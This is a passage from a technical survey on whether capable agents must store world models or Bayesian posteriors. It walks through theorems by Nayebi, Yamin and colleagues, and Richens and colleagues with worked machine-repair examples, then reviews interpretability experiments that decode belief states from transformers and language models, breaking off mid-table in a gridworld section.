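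Some environments offer no such tests. Nayebi's example amounts to a light that is about to turn either green forever or red forever, whatever anyone does. Suppose green has probability r > 1/2. Every test then has a success probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1, and the best report is L exactly when permanent green would count as success. The best report on each test is therefore the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. Perfect answers to every even bet would not reveal the agent's predictive state, and two histories that led to these two probabilities could share a memory value without making the agent's bets any worse.

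To recover the probabilities, Nayebi adds threshold bets, which work like the ticket prices in Wentworth's setting. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering an independent lottery that it wins with probability λ. It should choose the test whenever p_T(h) is greater than λ. The evaluator uses K evenly spaced values of λ, from 1/(2K) to 1 − 1/(2K), and records how often the agent chooses the test. Call this frequency p̂. If the agent's average regret is at most δ̄, then

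average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

An agent that acts as if the true probability p were p̂ makes a mistake at every threshold between p and p̂, and each mistake adds a loss equal to the distance from that threshold to p. The average loss over closely spaced thresholds is (p̂ − p)²/2. No other pattern of choices with the same p̂ has a lower average loss, because mistakes at the thresholds nearest to p add the smallest losses. The term 1/(4K²) allows for the gaps between thresholds.

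With ten thresholds and perfect play, the typical (root-mean-square) error in p̂ is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15. With only one threshold, the bound is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, because its choice reveals only whether the probability is above or below 1/2.

The inequality also has a consequence for memory. If the agent merges two histories whose success probabilities are p and p′, it gives the same p̂ after both, and this cannot be close to both p and p′. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least

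[(p − p′)² − 1/K²] / 8.

With many thresholds, merging the predictions 0.2 and 0.8 causes a regret of at least 0.045, while merging 0.8 and 0.985 causes a regret of at least 0.004. With threshold bets, merging any two different predictions therefore always causes some regret, as it does with a rich set of goals in the two-stage theorem. For similar predictions, this regret can be so small that an agent with an average regret of 1% could merge them.

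Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule that updates the predictions after each action and observation. This requires the stronger assumption that a finite list of core tests determines the updated predictions by linear formulas. The evaluator must also pose threshold bets after histories whose predictions differ enough to identify those formulas.

### When the environment itself is hidden

Yamin and colleagues study a problem in which the hidden variable is the environment, or domain. It stays the same throughout an episode and determines how the agent's actions change the state. The agent observes the current state and knows its goal, but it has to infer the domain from what has happened so far. Its actions depend only on its memory and its goal.

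Their first theorem concerns two domains that meet two conditions for some goal:

- There is a bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches in both domains. In each domain, the policy is in this state at a particular time t with probability at least ρ. The time may differ between domains.
- At the bottleneck, each domain has its own set of good actions, and the two sets do not overlap. Every good action is better by at least Δ than every action outside the set.

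Suppose that a single agent comes within ε of the best possible value in every domain and for every goal, and that rewards lose value by a factor β with each step of delay. In a domain that reaches the bottleneck at time t, the agent chooses an action outside the good set with probability at most

e = ε / (ρ β^t Δ).

Each such choice loses at least Δ, discounted by β^t, and the agent faces the choice with probability at least ρ. More frequent mistakes would therefore lose more than ε in total.

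The theorem compares what memory contains at the bottleneck in the two domains. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If e₁ and e₂ are the limits on mistakes in the two domains, then

distance between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂.

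The proof bounds the probability that the agent chooses an action that is good in the first domain. This probability is at least 1 − e₁ in the first domain. In the second it is at most e₂, because the two domains have no good actions in common. The agent applies the same rule to its memory in both domains, so its action probabilities can differ between them by no more than its memory distributions do. The memory distributions must therefore differ by at least 1 − e₁ − e₂.

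In the machine example, the two domains are a faulty machine and a sound one. The regulator reads the three sensors in turn and at step 4 decides whether to repair the machine. The right decision gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, so Δ = 1. The regulator always reaches the decision, so ρ = 1. With β = 0.9, the discount at step 4 is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A regulator that falls short of the best value by at most 0.098 in each domain makes the wrong decision at most 15% of the time, so the distance between its memory distributions is at least 0.7.

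A regulator that stores the majority vote meets the bound exactly. The vote is wrong 10.4% of the time in either domain, so the theorem requires a distance of at least 0.792. The regulator has "faulty" in memory with probability 0.896 when the machine is faulty and 0.104 when it is sound, a difference of 0.792.

The bound disappears once the permitted shortfall reaches ρβ^tΔ/2, which is 0.328 here. A regulator that remembered nothing about the sensors could have exactly this shortfall in each domain by tossing a coin. Discounting also weakens the bound. If the decision came at step 20, the discount would be 0.122, and a shortfall of 0.098 would imply nothing about memory.

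One memory value is enough for two domains if some action is good in both. Repairing is such an action when repairs are free and always work. The theorem also doesn't require memory to represent the domain in any particular way. If the agent reaches the bottleneck sooner in one domain than in the other, a step counter could be enough to distinguish them.

Yamin and colleagues measure the shortfall in each domain against the best policy for that domain, which an agent could follow only if it already knew which domain it was in. If the machine is faulty, for example, the best policy is to repair it without reading the sensors. Even a regulator that uses its readings perfectly therefore falls short by 0.068 in each domain. If the sensors gave no information, every regulator would fall short by at least 0.328 in at least one domain, and the theorem would not apply to any of them. The theorem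 is useful only when the agent can learn enough about its domain before it reaches the bottleneck.

### Decoding local dynamics from memory

A memory that uses one bit to distinguish two domains may contain no information about what each action does in either of them. The second theorem of Yamin and colleagues gives conditions under which memory determines the local dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state after each possible action.

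The first condition adds probe goals, each corresponding to a function that gives every possible next state a score between −1 and 1. The best achievable value after an action must equal the expected score of the next state, so the goal's value is a one-step prediction. Goals in this framework normally reward every transition, so we must assume that some goals have values that depend only on the next state. The scores may differ from the functions of interest by at most ε_span.

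The second condition is that memory is value-sufficient. There must be a rule that takes the memory, a probe goal and an action, and gives the true value of that action to within ε_val. This must hold in every domain and after every history that can occur there.

Under these conditions, if two histories lead to the same memory value, then the expected score of the next state differs between them by at most

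2(ε_val + ε_span)

for every action and every function of interest. The rule gives the same prediction for both histories, and each true value lies within ε_val of it, so the true values differ by at most 2ε_val. Replacing the scores with the functions of interest adds at most ε_span for each history.

Suppose a machine can be one of two makes, identified by a nameplate visible only at the start. A repair works with probability 0.9 on one make and 0.7 on the other. These probabilities are also the values of the action "repair" under a probe goal that scores 1 if the machine works at the next step and 0 otherwise. If memory must predict the values to within 0.05, it cannot merge the two makes, because no single number is within 0.05 of both 0.9 and 0.7. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, memory can merge them and predict 0.8 for both. The theorem then allows their dynamics to differ by up to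 0.2, which is the actual difference.

It follows that a decoder exists that maps the memory and an action to approximate probabilities for the next state. For each memory value, the proof picks one history that leads to it and uses the true probabilities after that history. This shows that memory contains the information, but doesn't give a way to extract it without knowing the true dynamics. An agent could also plan with the decoded dynamics under the further assumption that small errors in these probabilities cause only small errors in the values of longer plans.

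The result depends mostly on the assumption about memory. If memory determines the expected score of the next state for many different functions, it follows easily that memory determines the distribution of the next state. Good performance on the probe goals would not guarantee value-sufficiency, because an agent can choose the best action without knowing its value. For example, if repairing is the best action for both makes of machine, an agent can act perfectly without remembering the nameplate.

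Value-sufficiency also fails when the evidence about the domain is inconclusive. After any pattern of sensor readings, the machine may be faulty or sound. A repair is the right decision with probability 1 in one domain and 0 in the other, and no single prediction can be closer than 0.5 to both values. A regulator that stores the exact posterior therefore fails the condition, even though no memory could do better. Nayebi's tests avoid this problem because p_T(h) is the probability given the history, which averages over what the agent cannot know.

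### How the assumptions compare

| Result | Assumption about the agent | Standard of comparison | What memory must separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage theorem | Optimal play in a rich set of games | Best output given the full observation | Any two different posteriors |
| Nayebi, merging theorem | Low average regret on bets | Best bet given the history | Most pairs of histories that call for confident, opposite bets |
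| Yamin and colleagues, first theorem | Small shortfall in every domain and for every goal | Best policy for each domain | Domains whose good actions at a bottleneck do not overlap |
| Yamin and colleagues, second theorem | Memory predicts the values of probe goals | True values in each domain | Local dynamics that differ on the probes |

All four results concern only the distinctions that the chosen tasks test, but they differ in how much rare cases matter. Nayebi's assumption limits an average across tests, so an agent can fail badly on a few and still satisfy it. The first theorem of Yamin and colleagues requires good performance in every domain, so a domain that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

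Neither the merging theorem nor the bottleneck theorem requires memory to be small, so an agent that stored its whole history would satisfy both conclusions. Nayebi adds an assumption of minimal storage, similar to Wentworth's, only for a result about two agents with the same tasks.

A history's record marks each test L if its success probability given that history is at least 1/2 + γ, R if it is at most 1/2 − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. Suppose two agents can each bring their regret as close to 0 as desired, and each stores histories with the same record as the same memory value. Suppose also that whenever two records differ, the evaluation includes a test marked L in one and R in the other. Then the two agents' memories correspond one-to-one on the histories the evaluation covers, though their labels may differ.

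If the only test is to open the machine and γ is 0.3, both agents must store the majority vote. At γ = 0.4, however, the records after one alarm and after two would both be "unclear", so each agent would have to merge those histories. Merging them gives an average regret of 0.375 on the even bet, so no agent could meet all the conditions.

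## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

Another line of work also gives an agent many goals, but recovers the model from the agent's whole policy instead of its memory. The policy is the rule that fixes the agent's action for every history and every goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), also cited as *General agents need world models*, contains the main result. If an agent does well enough at a large set of goals, an outsider can work out how the environment behaves, to within a known error, just by posing goals to the agent and watching its choices.

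### Goals built from steps

The environment has finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities stay fixed over time. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximate table of these probabilities.

A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in a fixed order, and a goal's depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal may also allow alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

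The agent is deterministic, and its regret is at most δ on every goal up to some depth. Regret is again measured as a share of the best possible success rate.

### The point at which the agent switches

Suppose the agent can see whether a machine is working or faulty, and can either repair it or wait. A repair attempt fixes a faulty machine with probability p = 0.7, and the outsider wants to find p. The outsider gives the agent an either-or goal about the next n = 20 attempts to repair a faulty machine. At most k of them must succeed if the agent's first action is "repair", and more than k must succeed if its first action is "wait".

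The first action serves only as an answer. After each success the agent must wait for a new fault before it can try again, but the goal has no deadline and a new fault is certain to come eventually. The number of successes X therefore has a binomial distribution, and the agent's only real decision is which answer to give.

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k | Better answer | Regret from the other answer |
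|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.228 | 0.772 | more than k | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.392 | 0.608 | more than k | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.584 | 0.416 | at most k | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most k | 0.69 |

The outsider raises k from 0 and records k\*, the first value at which the agent answers "at most k". An optimal agent switches at the median of X, which is 14 here, so the estimate k\*/n is 0.70. An agent with regret up to 0.4 may answer wrongly at 13 or 14, but not at 12 or 15, so it switches at 13, 14 or 15, and the estimate is 0.65, 0.70 or 0.75.

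For the general bound, consider the agent's answers on either side of the switch. Its answer at k\* implies that P(X ≤ k\*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and its answer at k\* − 1 implies the same for P(X ≥ k\*). If k\* were far from the mean np, one of these probabilities would be too small. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability of landing t or more standard deviations beyond the mean on a given side is at most 1/(1 + t²). So k\* lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean, which gives

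|k\*/n − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

Each try adds two steps to the goal and the opening answer adds one, so a goal with n tries has depth 2n + 1.

With 20 tries and δ = 0.4, the bound is 0.13, which is looser than the actual maximum error of 0.05. With 2,000 tries, the bound falls to 0.013. Even the choices of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) would reveal p to within 0.013 if it did so on goals with 12,000 tries. As n grows, the thresholds at which the answer is in real doubt become a smaller share of the total, so even a weak guarantee is enough to locate the switch precisely.

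The agent doesn't need to know about rare events. If a repair starts a fire one time in a hundred, the probability of no fires in 20 repairs is 0.82. An optimal agent would therefore answer "at most 0" about fires, just as it would if repairs never caused them.

### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. Each agent learned an explicit model from those steps and planned with it, but the extraction procedure had access only to the agent's choices.

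| Steps of training | Mean error, goal setting 10 | Mean error, goal setting 50 | Mean error, goal setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The "goal setting" is the maximum goal depth used in the extraction. Deeper goals reduced the error, but only up to a point. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own models. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times. If an event has probability 0.2, its frequency in 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

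All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked when their average regret was low. The agents were built around explicit models, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure but gives no evidence about agents trained without such a model.

### Why one-step goals force nothing

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability when its goals must be met at the very next step. To get a faulty machine working by the next step, the agent only has to know that repairing is more likely to help than waiting. It would make the same choice whether repairs worked 90% of the time or 20%. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, and the probability of a given transition could be anything from 0 to 1.

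The lack of a known probability for comparison is a bigger obstacle than the short horizon. Threshold bets provide a known probability, so they can reveal the probability of an event only one step away. In the either-or goals, the threshold k serves the same purpose as the price of a ticket, but the agent needs many tries to make the comparison precise enough.

### Average regret and randomised answers

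A limit on regret for every goal is very demanding. Suppose an agent believes that repairs work 73% of the time when the true figure is 70%. With 2,000 tries and k = 1,430, it answers "more than k", which succeeds with probability about 0.07. Its regret on that goal is over 0.9, even though its model is almost right.

Nayebi replaces this requirement with a limit δ̄ on average regret over all transitions and all thresholds, and allows the agent to randomise. Let q_k be the probability that it answers "at most k". The estimate is

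p̂ = (1/n) [ Σₖ (1 − q_k) − 1/2 ],

where k runs from 0 to n, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end. For an optimal agent, the sum counts the thresholds below the median. In general, the average error over all transitions is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c(γ), plus a term of order 1/n,

where c(γ) is the factor from the betting results and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The first term covers thresholds at which the two answers are nearly equally good, so that regret barely constrains the choice. The second limits wrong answers everywhere else. With γ = 0.3, an average regret of 0.03 and 2,000 tries, the two terms come to 0.045 and 0.04.

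Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second. For example, the agent that believes the probability is 73% answers wrongly at the thresholds between 70% and 73% of n. These make up 3% of all thresholds, so its average regret stays near 0.03 however large n becomes. If the limit applied to each goal's regret instead of the average, that agent would exceed it once n was large enough.

If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered table predicts the effects of actions, including those the agent would not normally take. It doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with two environments that have identical tables. Suppose two repair methods each work half the time. They might succeed on the same machines or on opposite ones, and the table would be the same, so it can't show whether a machine that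 one method fixed would also have been fixed by the other.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns changes in the environment rather than the goal. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a machine's heat and vibration always rise together. An agent can plan with their joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other, but if someone installs a cooling fan, the agent needs to know whether reducing the heat will also reduce the vibration.

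### When the agent cannot see the state

The extraction method requires the agent's success rate to depend on a single transition probability. Nayebi points out that this fails when observations are noisy, because the success rate then combines the effects of several hidden states, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour.

Suppose machines come in two makes that look alike, and each try uses a new machine that is equally likely to be either make. Repairs work with probability 0.9 on one make and 0.5 on the other. The agent sees successes at a rate of 0.7, exactly as it would if there were only one make and repairs worked on it with probability 0.7. An optimal agent switches at k = 14 out of 20 in both environments, so an outsider can't tell from its answers which environment it is in.

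Cifuentes nevertheless proves that the extraction theorem holds under partial observability, with the same error bound as for a randomising agent that sees everything. The outsider recovers the full table of transition probabilities between hidden states, even if every state produces the same observation. In the example, the table includes both 0.9 and 0.5.

The explanation is that the theorem defines goals in terms of the true states, including those the agent can't see. One goal might require that at most k of the next 20 repairs on the first make succeed. The agent can repair every machine that arrives, and eventually 20 of them will have been of the first make, although the agent never knows which. In Cifuentes's proof the agent moves at random after its opening answer, which is as good as any other strategy because goals have no deadline. Its chance of success then depends only on the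 true probability of 0.9 and on its opening answer. An optimal agent switches answers at k = 18.

This result shows that an agent competent at such goals has information about the hidden dynamics, but not that an agent could acquire this information from its observations. If the two makes always look alike, the agent would have to get the figures elsewhere, such as from its designer or from feedback on whether it had met earlier goals. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and adds that a penalty for taking too long might make it false. If goals referred only to observations, the agent could be optimal while knowing only the overall rate of 0.7. It is an open question which transitions an outsider could then recover.

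Randomisation alone reduces precision somewhat. Cifuentes requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses every answer by coin toss has regret of at most 1/2 but reveals nothing about the environment. For δ = 0.4, p = 0.7 and 2,000 tries, the bound is about 0.021, compared with 0.013 for a deterministic agent.

### Simpler goals

The either-or goals look simple in words but allow many sequences. Exactly 14 successes in 20 tries can occur in 38,760 orders, and the formal goal lists each order as an alternative. For a deterministic agent that sees the state, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives, r successes in a row or j failures in a row, are enough. The best probabilities of meeting them are p^r and (1 − p)^j, so the agent's preference shows which is larger.

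With p = 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (0.343) to one failure (0.3), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (0.240). These two preferences imply that p is between 0.682 and 0.724. Comparing ten failures with 33 and then 34 successes narrows the range to 0.697–0.701. The error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. Cifuentes also proves this rate for agents with a regret below 1/2.

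The drawback is that the agent must choose well between very unlikely outcomes. Runs of ten failures, 33 successes or 34 successes each have a probability of between five and eight in a million. Regret can still be large on such goals when measured as a share of the best possible success rate, but an agent rewarded in training only for achieving its goals would have little incentive to choose well on them.

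### Models of part of the environment

Real agents may be competent in only part of their environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) restricts the theorem to affordances, the pairs of a state and an action in which the action reliably has its intended result. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm next to the block, but not for one across the room. The outsider then recovers transition probabilities only for affordances.

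They also let the agent break its regret limit on some goals. Let ζ be the largest permitted shortfall in the probability of success, and let δ now be an upper limit on the probability that the agent exceeds ζ on a goal. The chance that the error in the recovered model exceeds φ + ε is at most

ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For ζ = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 2,000, φ is 0.014, and the error exceeds 0.024 with a probability below one in ten thousand. This figure depends on failures on different goals being independent, which seems doubtful for either-or goals. An agent that mistakes 0.7 for 0.73 fails at a run of neighbouring thresholds for the same reason.

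Khetarpal and colleagues use a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions, and compare a search over all actions with one limited to actions the language model classifies as feasible. With three blocks to arrange, the limited search finished in 5 steps on average, while the full search had not finished after 10. This supports the usefulness of partial models, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the experiments don't extract anything from a policy.

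Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give the agent only one goal, which is to maximise a reward that depends on the state. (This is a later version of their paper on world models in optimal reward maximizers.) They find that an outsider who starts with no knowledge of the environment would learn exactly N log₂ m bits about it from the optimal policy, where N is the number of states and m the number of actions.

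There are m^N policies that assign one of m actions to each of N states. The proof uses the fact that swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives N log₂ m bits of information about the environment, because it cuts the possibilities by a factor of m^N. This holds for every reward function that isn't constant, and for total, discounted or average reward (with a minor condition when there is only one step).

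For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues tested, this comes to 46 bits. Specifying such an environment can take 1,900 independent probabilities, so a policy for one reward gives very little information about each. The exact figure also depends on the outsider initially treating all actions alike. Someone who already knew that repairs fix faulty machines would learn less from seeing an agent repair one.

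### An extractable model and a stored posterior

The extraction theorems concern transition probabilities, which describe how machines behave in general and stay the same from day to day, whereas the two-stage theorem concerns a posterior over one machine's condition, which changes with every sensor reading. An agent that can see the state doesn't need to store this posterior, but its policy may still reveal all the transition probabilities.

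The two can coincide if the unknown S is the table, X is the agent's past experience and M is whatever the agent retains from training. Even then, the theorems use different standards of performance. Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment, so it must be nearly right about p. Wentworth's regulator only has to do as well as its evidence allows, but it must keep track of its uncertainty.

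Suppose one regulator has seen 5 successes in 10 repairs and another has seen 50 in 100, and both initially considered every value of p equally likely. Each would switch at k = 10 out of 20, so the outsider would recover p = 0.5 from both. But their posteriors differ. The first regulator should give much more probability to values of p far from 0.5, so it should pay more for a ticket that pays out only if all of the next 20 repairs succeed. A rich set of goals would include such tickets, so a regulator that might face them must remember how many repairs it has seen as well as the share that succeeded.

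## What trained neural networks have been found to store

The theorems assume perfect or nearly perfect play, and Wentworth's also assumes minimal memory. Ordinary training guarantees neither, so only experiments can show whether trained networks keep a posterior. Most of the relevant experiments build on work by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next letter in sequences generated by a process with a hidden state. They then looked for the posterior over that state in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction.

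### A posterior in a small transformer

The process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. In the settings that *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives for this network, the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

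An observer who knows these probabilities can update its belief about the state after each letter, as a controller does, but without actions. If all three states start equally likely, an A raises the probability of state A to 0.85. If a B follows, the probabilities become 0.355 for state A, 0.593 for B and 0.052 for C. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a network is unlikely to match that pattern by accident.

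At each position in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. In this network the list, a, has 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for every input sequence, then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to that posterior. The fitted values reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

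A regression with 64 inputs can fit some patterns by chance, so the experiment included several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone did not produce it. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the posteriors were shuffled among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

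However, Mess3 cannot show that the network stores more than its next prediction. The next letter is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659 b_A, where b_A is the posterior probability of state A, and the same formula holds for the other letters. Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore compute numbers that determine the posterior.

### Why the next letter's probabilities are not enough

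A second process separates the two possibilities. It emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three starts, the second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the first digit helps determine the third, so an observer who forgot the first would predict the third no better than chance.

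The two-stage theorem has the same structure, with the second digit acting as the later information. If the second digit is 0, the right prediction for the third digit is the first digit, and if it is 1, the right prediction is the opposite of the first digit. Training a network only to predict the next digit can therefore reward it for keeping information that its next prediction doesn't need.

This process has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these posteriors with the distances between the network's representations of them. The true distances explained 95% of the variation in the network's distances, while distances between next-digit probabilities explained only 31%. The posterior could be read from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. It makes sense that the last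 layer was not enough, because it is used only to predict the next digit.

The theorem does not strictly require this result, because Wentworth's regulator can use its observation only through its memory, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions in the sequence. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for storing the posterior is much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks, which carry a single memory from step to step. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the binary task perfectly without a linear representation of the posterior.

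*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that training transformers only to predict the next token (a letter, word or other unit of text) does not inherently encourage them to compress the past into a compact state. The paper adds a second objective, which trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. In theory, this pushes the internal states towards belief states.

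### Other networks, and how a transformer computes the posterior

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found similar structure in transformers and two kinds of recurrent network. Untrained networks gave much larger errors, which again suggests that the structure comes from training.

They also tested processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate but that a few numbers can still describe. One of these can be described compactly using a single quantum bit. The trained networks ran on ordinary computers, yet their activations matched the compact description. So the posterior over a given list of hidden states is not always the right thing to look for. The networks retained something closer to the predictive state in Nayebi's theorems, which distinguishes pasts by what they imply about the future.

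Bayesian updating works one letter at a time, but a transformer processes all the earlier letters in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this in Mess3. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, adds a separate correction for each earlier letter. If the state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back.

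The sum is only an approximation. For example, if x = 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6, then after a long run of A's, adding the separate corrections would give a probability of about 0.93 for state A, but the true posterior is about 0.82. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, adjusts the sums to approximately the right posteriors.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

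A successful read-out shows that the activations contain the information. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. The 2024 experiments did not include such a test, but Emneby and colleagues later ran one on the same Mess3 network. They altered its activations so that the read-out gave a chosen posterior, then compared the network's predictions with those implied by that posterior.

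| Method for finding the directions | Error of the read-out | Error of predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search using interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method used in 2024, gave the most accurate read-out, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the predictions. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

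w = C / (v + λ/n),

where v is the variance of the activations in that direction, C is their covariance with the target, and n is the number of samples. Ridge regression penalises large weights by setting λ above 0, while ordinary regression has λ = 0. If a direction hardly varies, ordinary regression can give it an enormous weight on the basis of a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ received 91.5% of the squared weight.

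Testing on new data does not reveal that the ordinary read-out has no influence on the predictions. On sequences left out of the fit, it was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge read-out. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by checking which value gave the best control over the predictions, so their ridge result depends partly on interventions.

Their test supports part of the original finding, since the network does use some directions that encode the posterior. But they changed the activations at the last step before the output, and in Mess3 the posterior and the next letter's probabilities determine each other. The result therefore can't show whether the network uses the posterior for anything beyond predicting the next letter.

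In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear read-outs recovered a separate posterior for each agent's hidden state, with R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the activations for one agent's state with those from another sequence moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those of a Bayesian observer with the substituted belief. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

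### What training leaves out

Keeping separate posteriors also saves space. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, where two numbers can describe the belief about each. A joint belief about all five would in general take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, but ten are enough because the processes are independent. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations.

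They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. If an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about each of the five processes should depend on its beliefs about the others, so ten numbers no longer capture the full posterior. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions early in training. They later used more dimensions when there was a lot of noise, but stayed close to ten when noise affected only 20% of tokens. This suggests that a network can predict fairly well while dropping distinctions that the exact posterior contains, though the remaining 5% of the variance could contain some of the missing information.

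An agent trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) can also learn to discard parts of the posterior. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that, during training, the networks' memory gained information about the hidden variables that mattered for the task and lost information about the others. One would expect the same of a regulator with one fixed task.

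### Language models reading unfamiliar sequences

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models received no further training, so they had to infer from each sequence both how the process worked and what state it was in. Linear read-outs recovered the posterior with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

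A high R² alone proves little here, because posteriors were surprisingly easy to decode even when the letters in the sequence were independent or depended only on the previous letter. In most cases, the read-out did better on sequences from the real process. For two of the four families of processes, it also did better than a read-out based on the next letter's true probabilities, so the activations in those families contained more than these probabilities.

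Balcells and colleagues then inserted a different posterior at the last ten positions. The predictions moved towards those implied by the new posterior, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. They do not establish whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the prediction of the next letter influences later predictions.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports clear cases of models holding information they did not use. In one model, when the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, the posterior was easy to decode from the earliest layers, but replacing the entire residual stream there, at the current position, did not redirect the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the sequences poorly, the read-out was accurate but the interventions failed completely.

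Balcells and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction, while Dai and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a limited window of recent observations and don't update a posterior step by step. The evidence is partly compatible with both descriptions, because a posterior based on the last few letters is often close to the one based on the whole sequence. The model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Reading the posterior accurately from a model's internal activity therefore doesn't show that the model carries it forward from one letter to the next.

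### A gridworld with hidden controls

Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems on agents that act. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork, where one arm leads up and the other down, and its goal is to reach the end of one of them. In the normal domain, the "up" and "down" actions move the agent in those directions, and in the swapped domain they are reversed. Nothing before the fork shows the agent which domain it is in, so it has to try one of the two actions there and see which way it moves.

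Yamin and colleagues compared six agents, each trained eight times. Two had no memory and saw only the current position and goal, except that one was also given the domain's name. Another saw its last few positions and actions. The other three had recurrent memories, and one of those was also given the domain's name. After training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each agent's activations at the fork to test whether it could identify the domain. They also trained a small network to predict the next position from the activations and the chosen action.

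| Agent | Success rate | Domain read correctly on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next position | Error when ignoring the activations |
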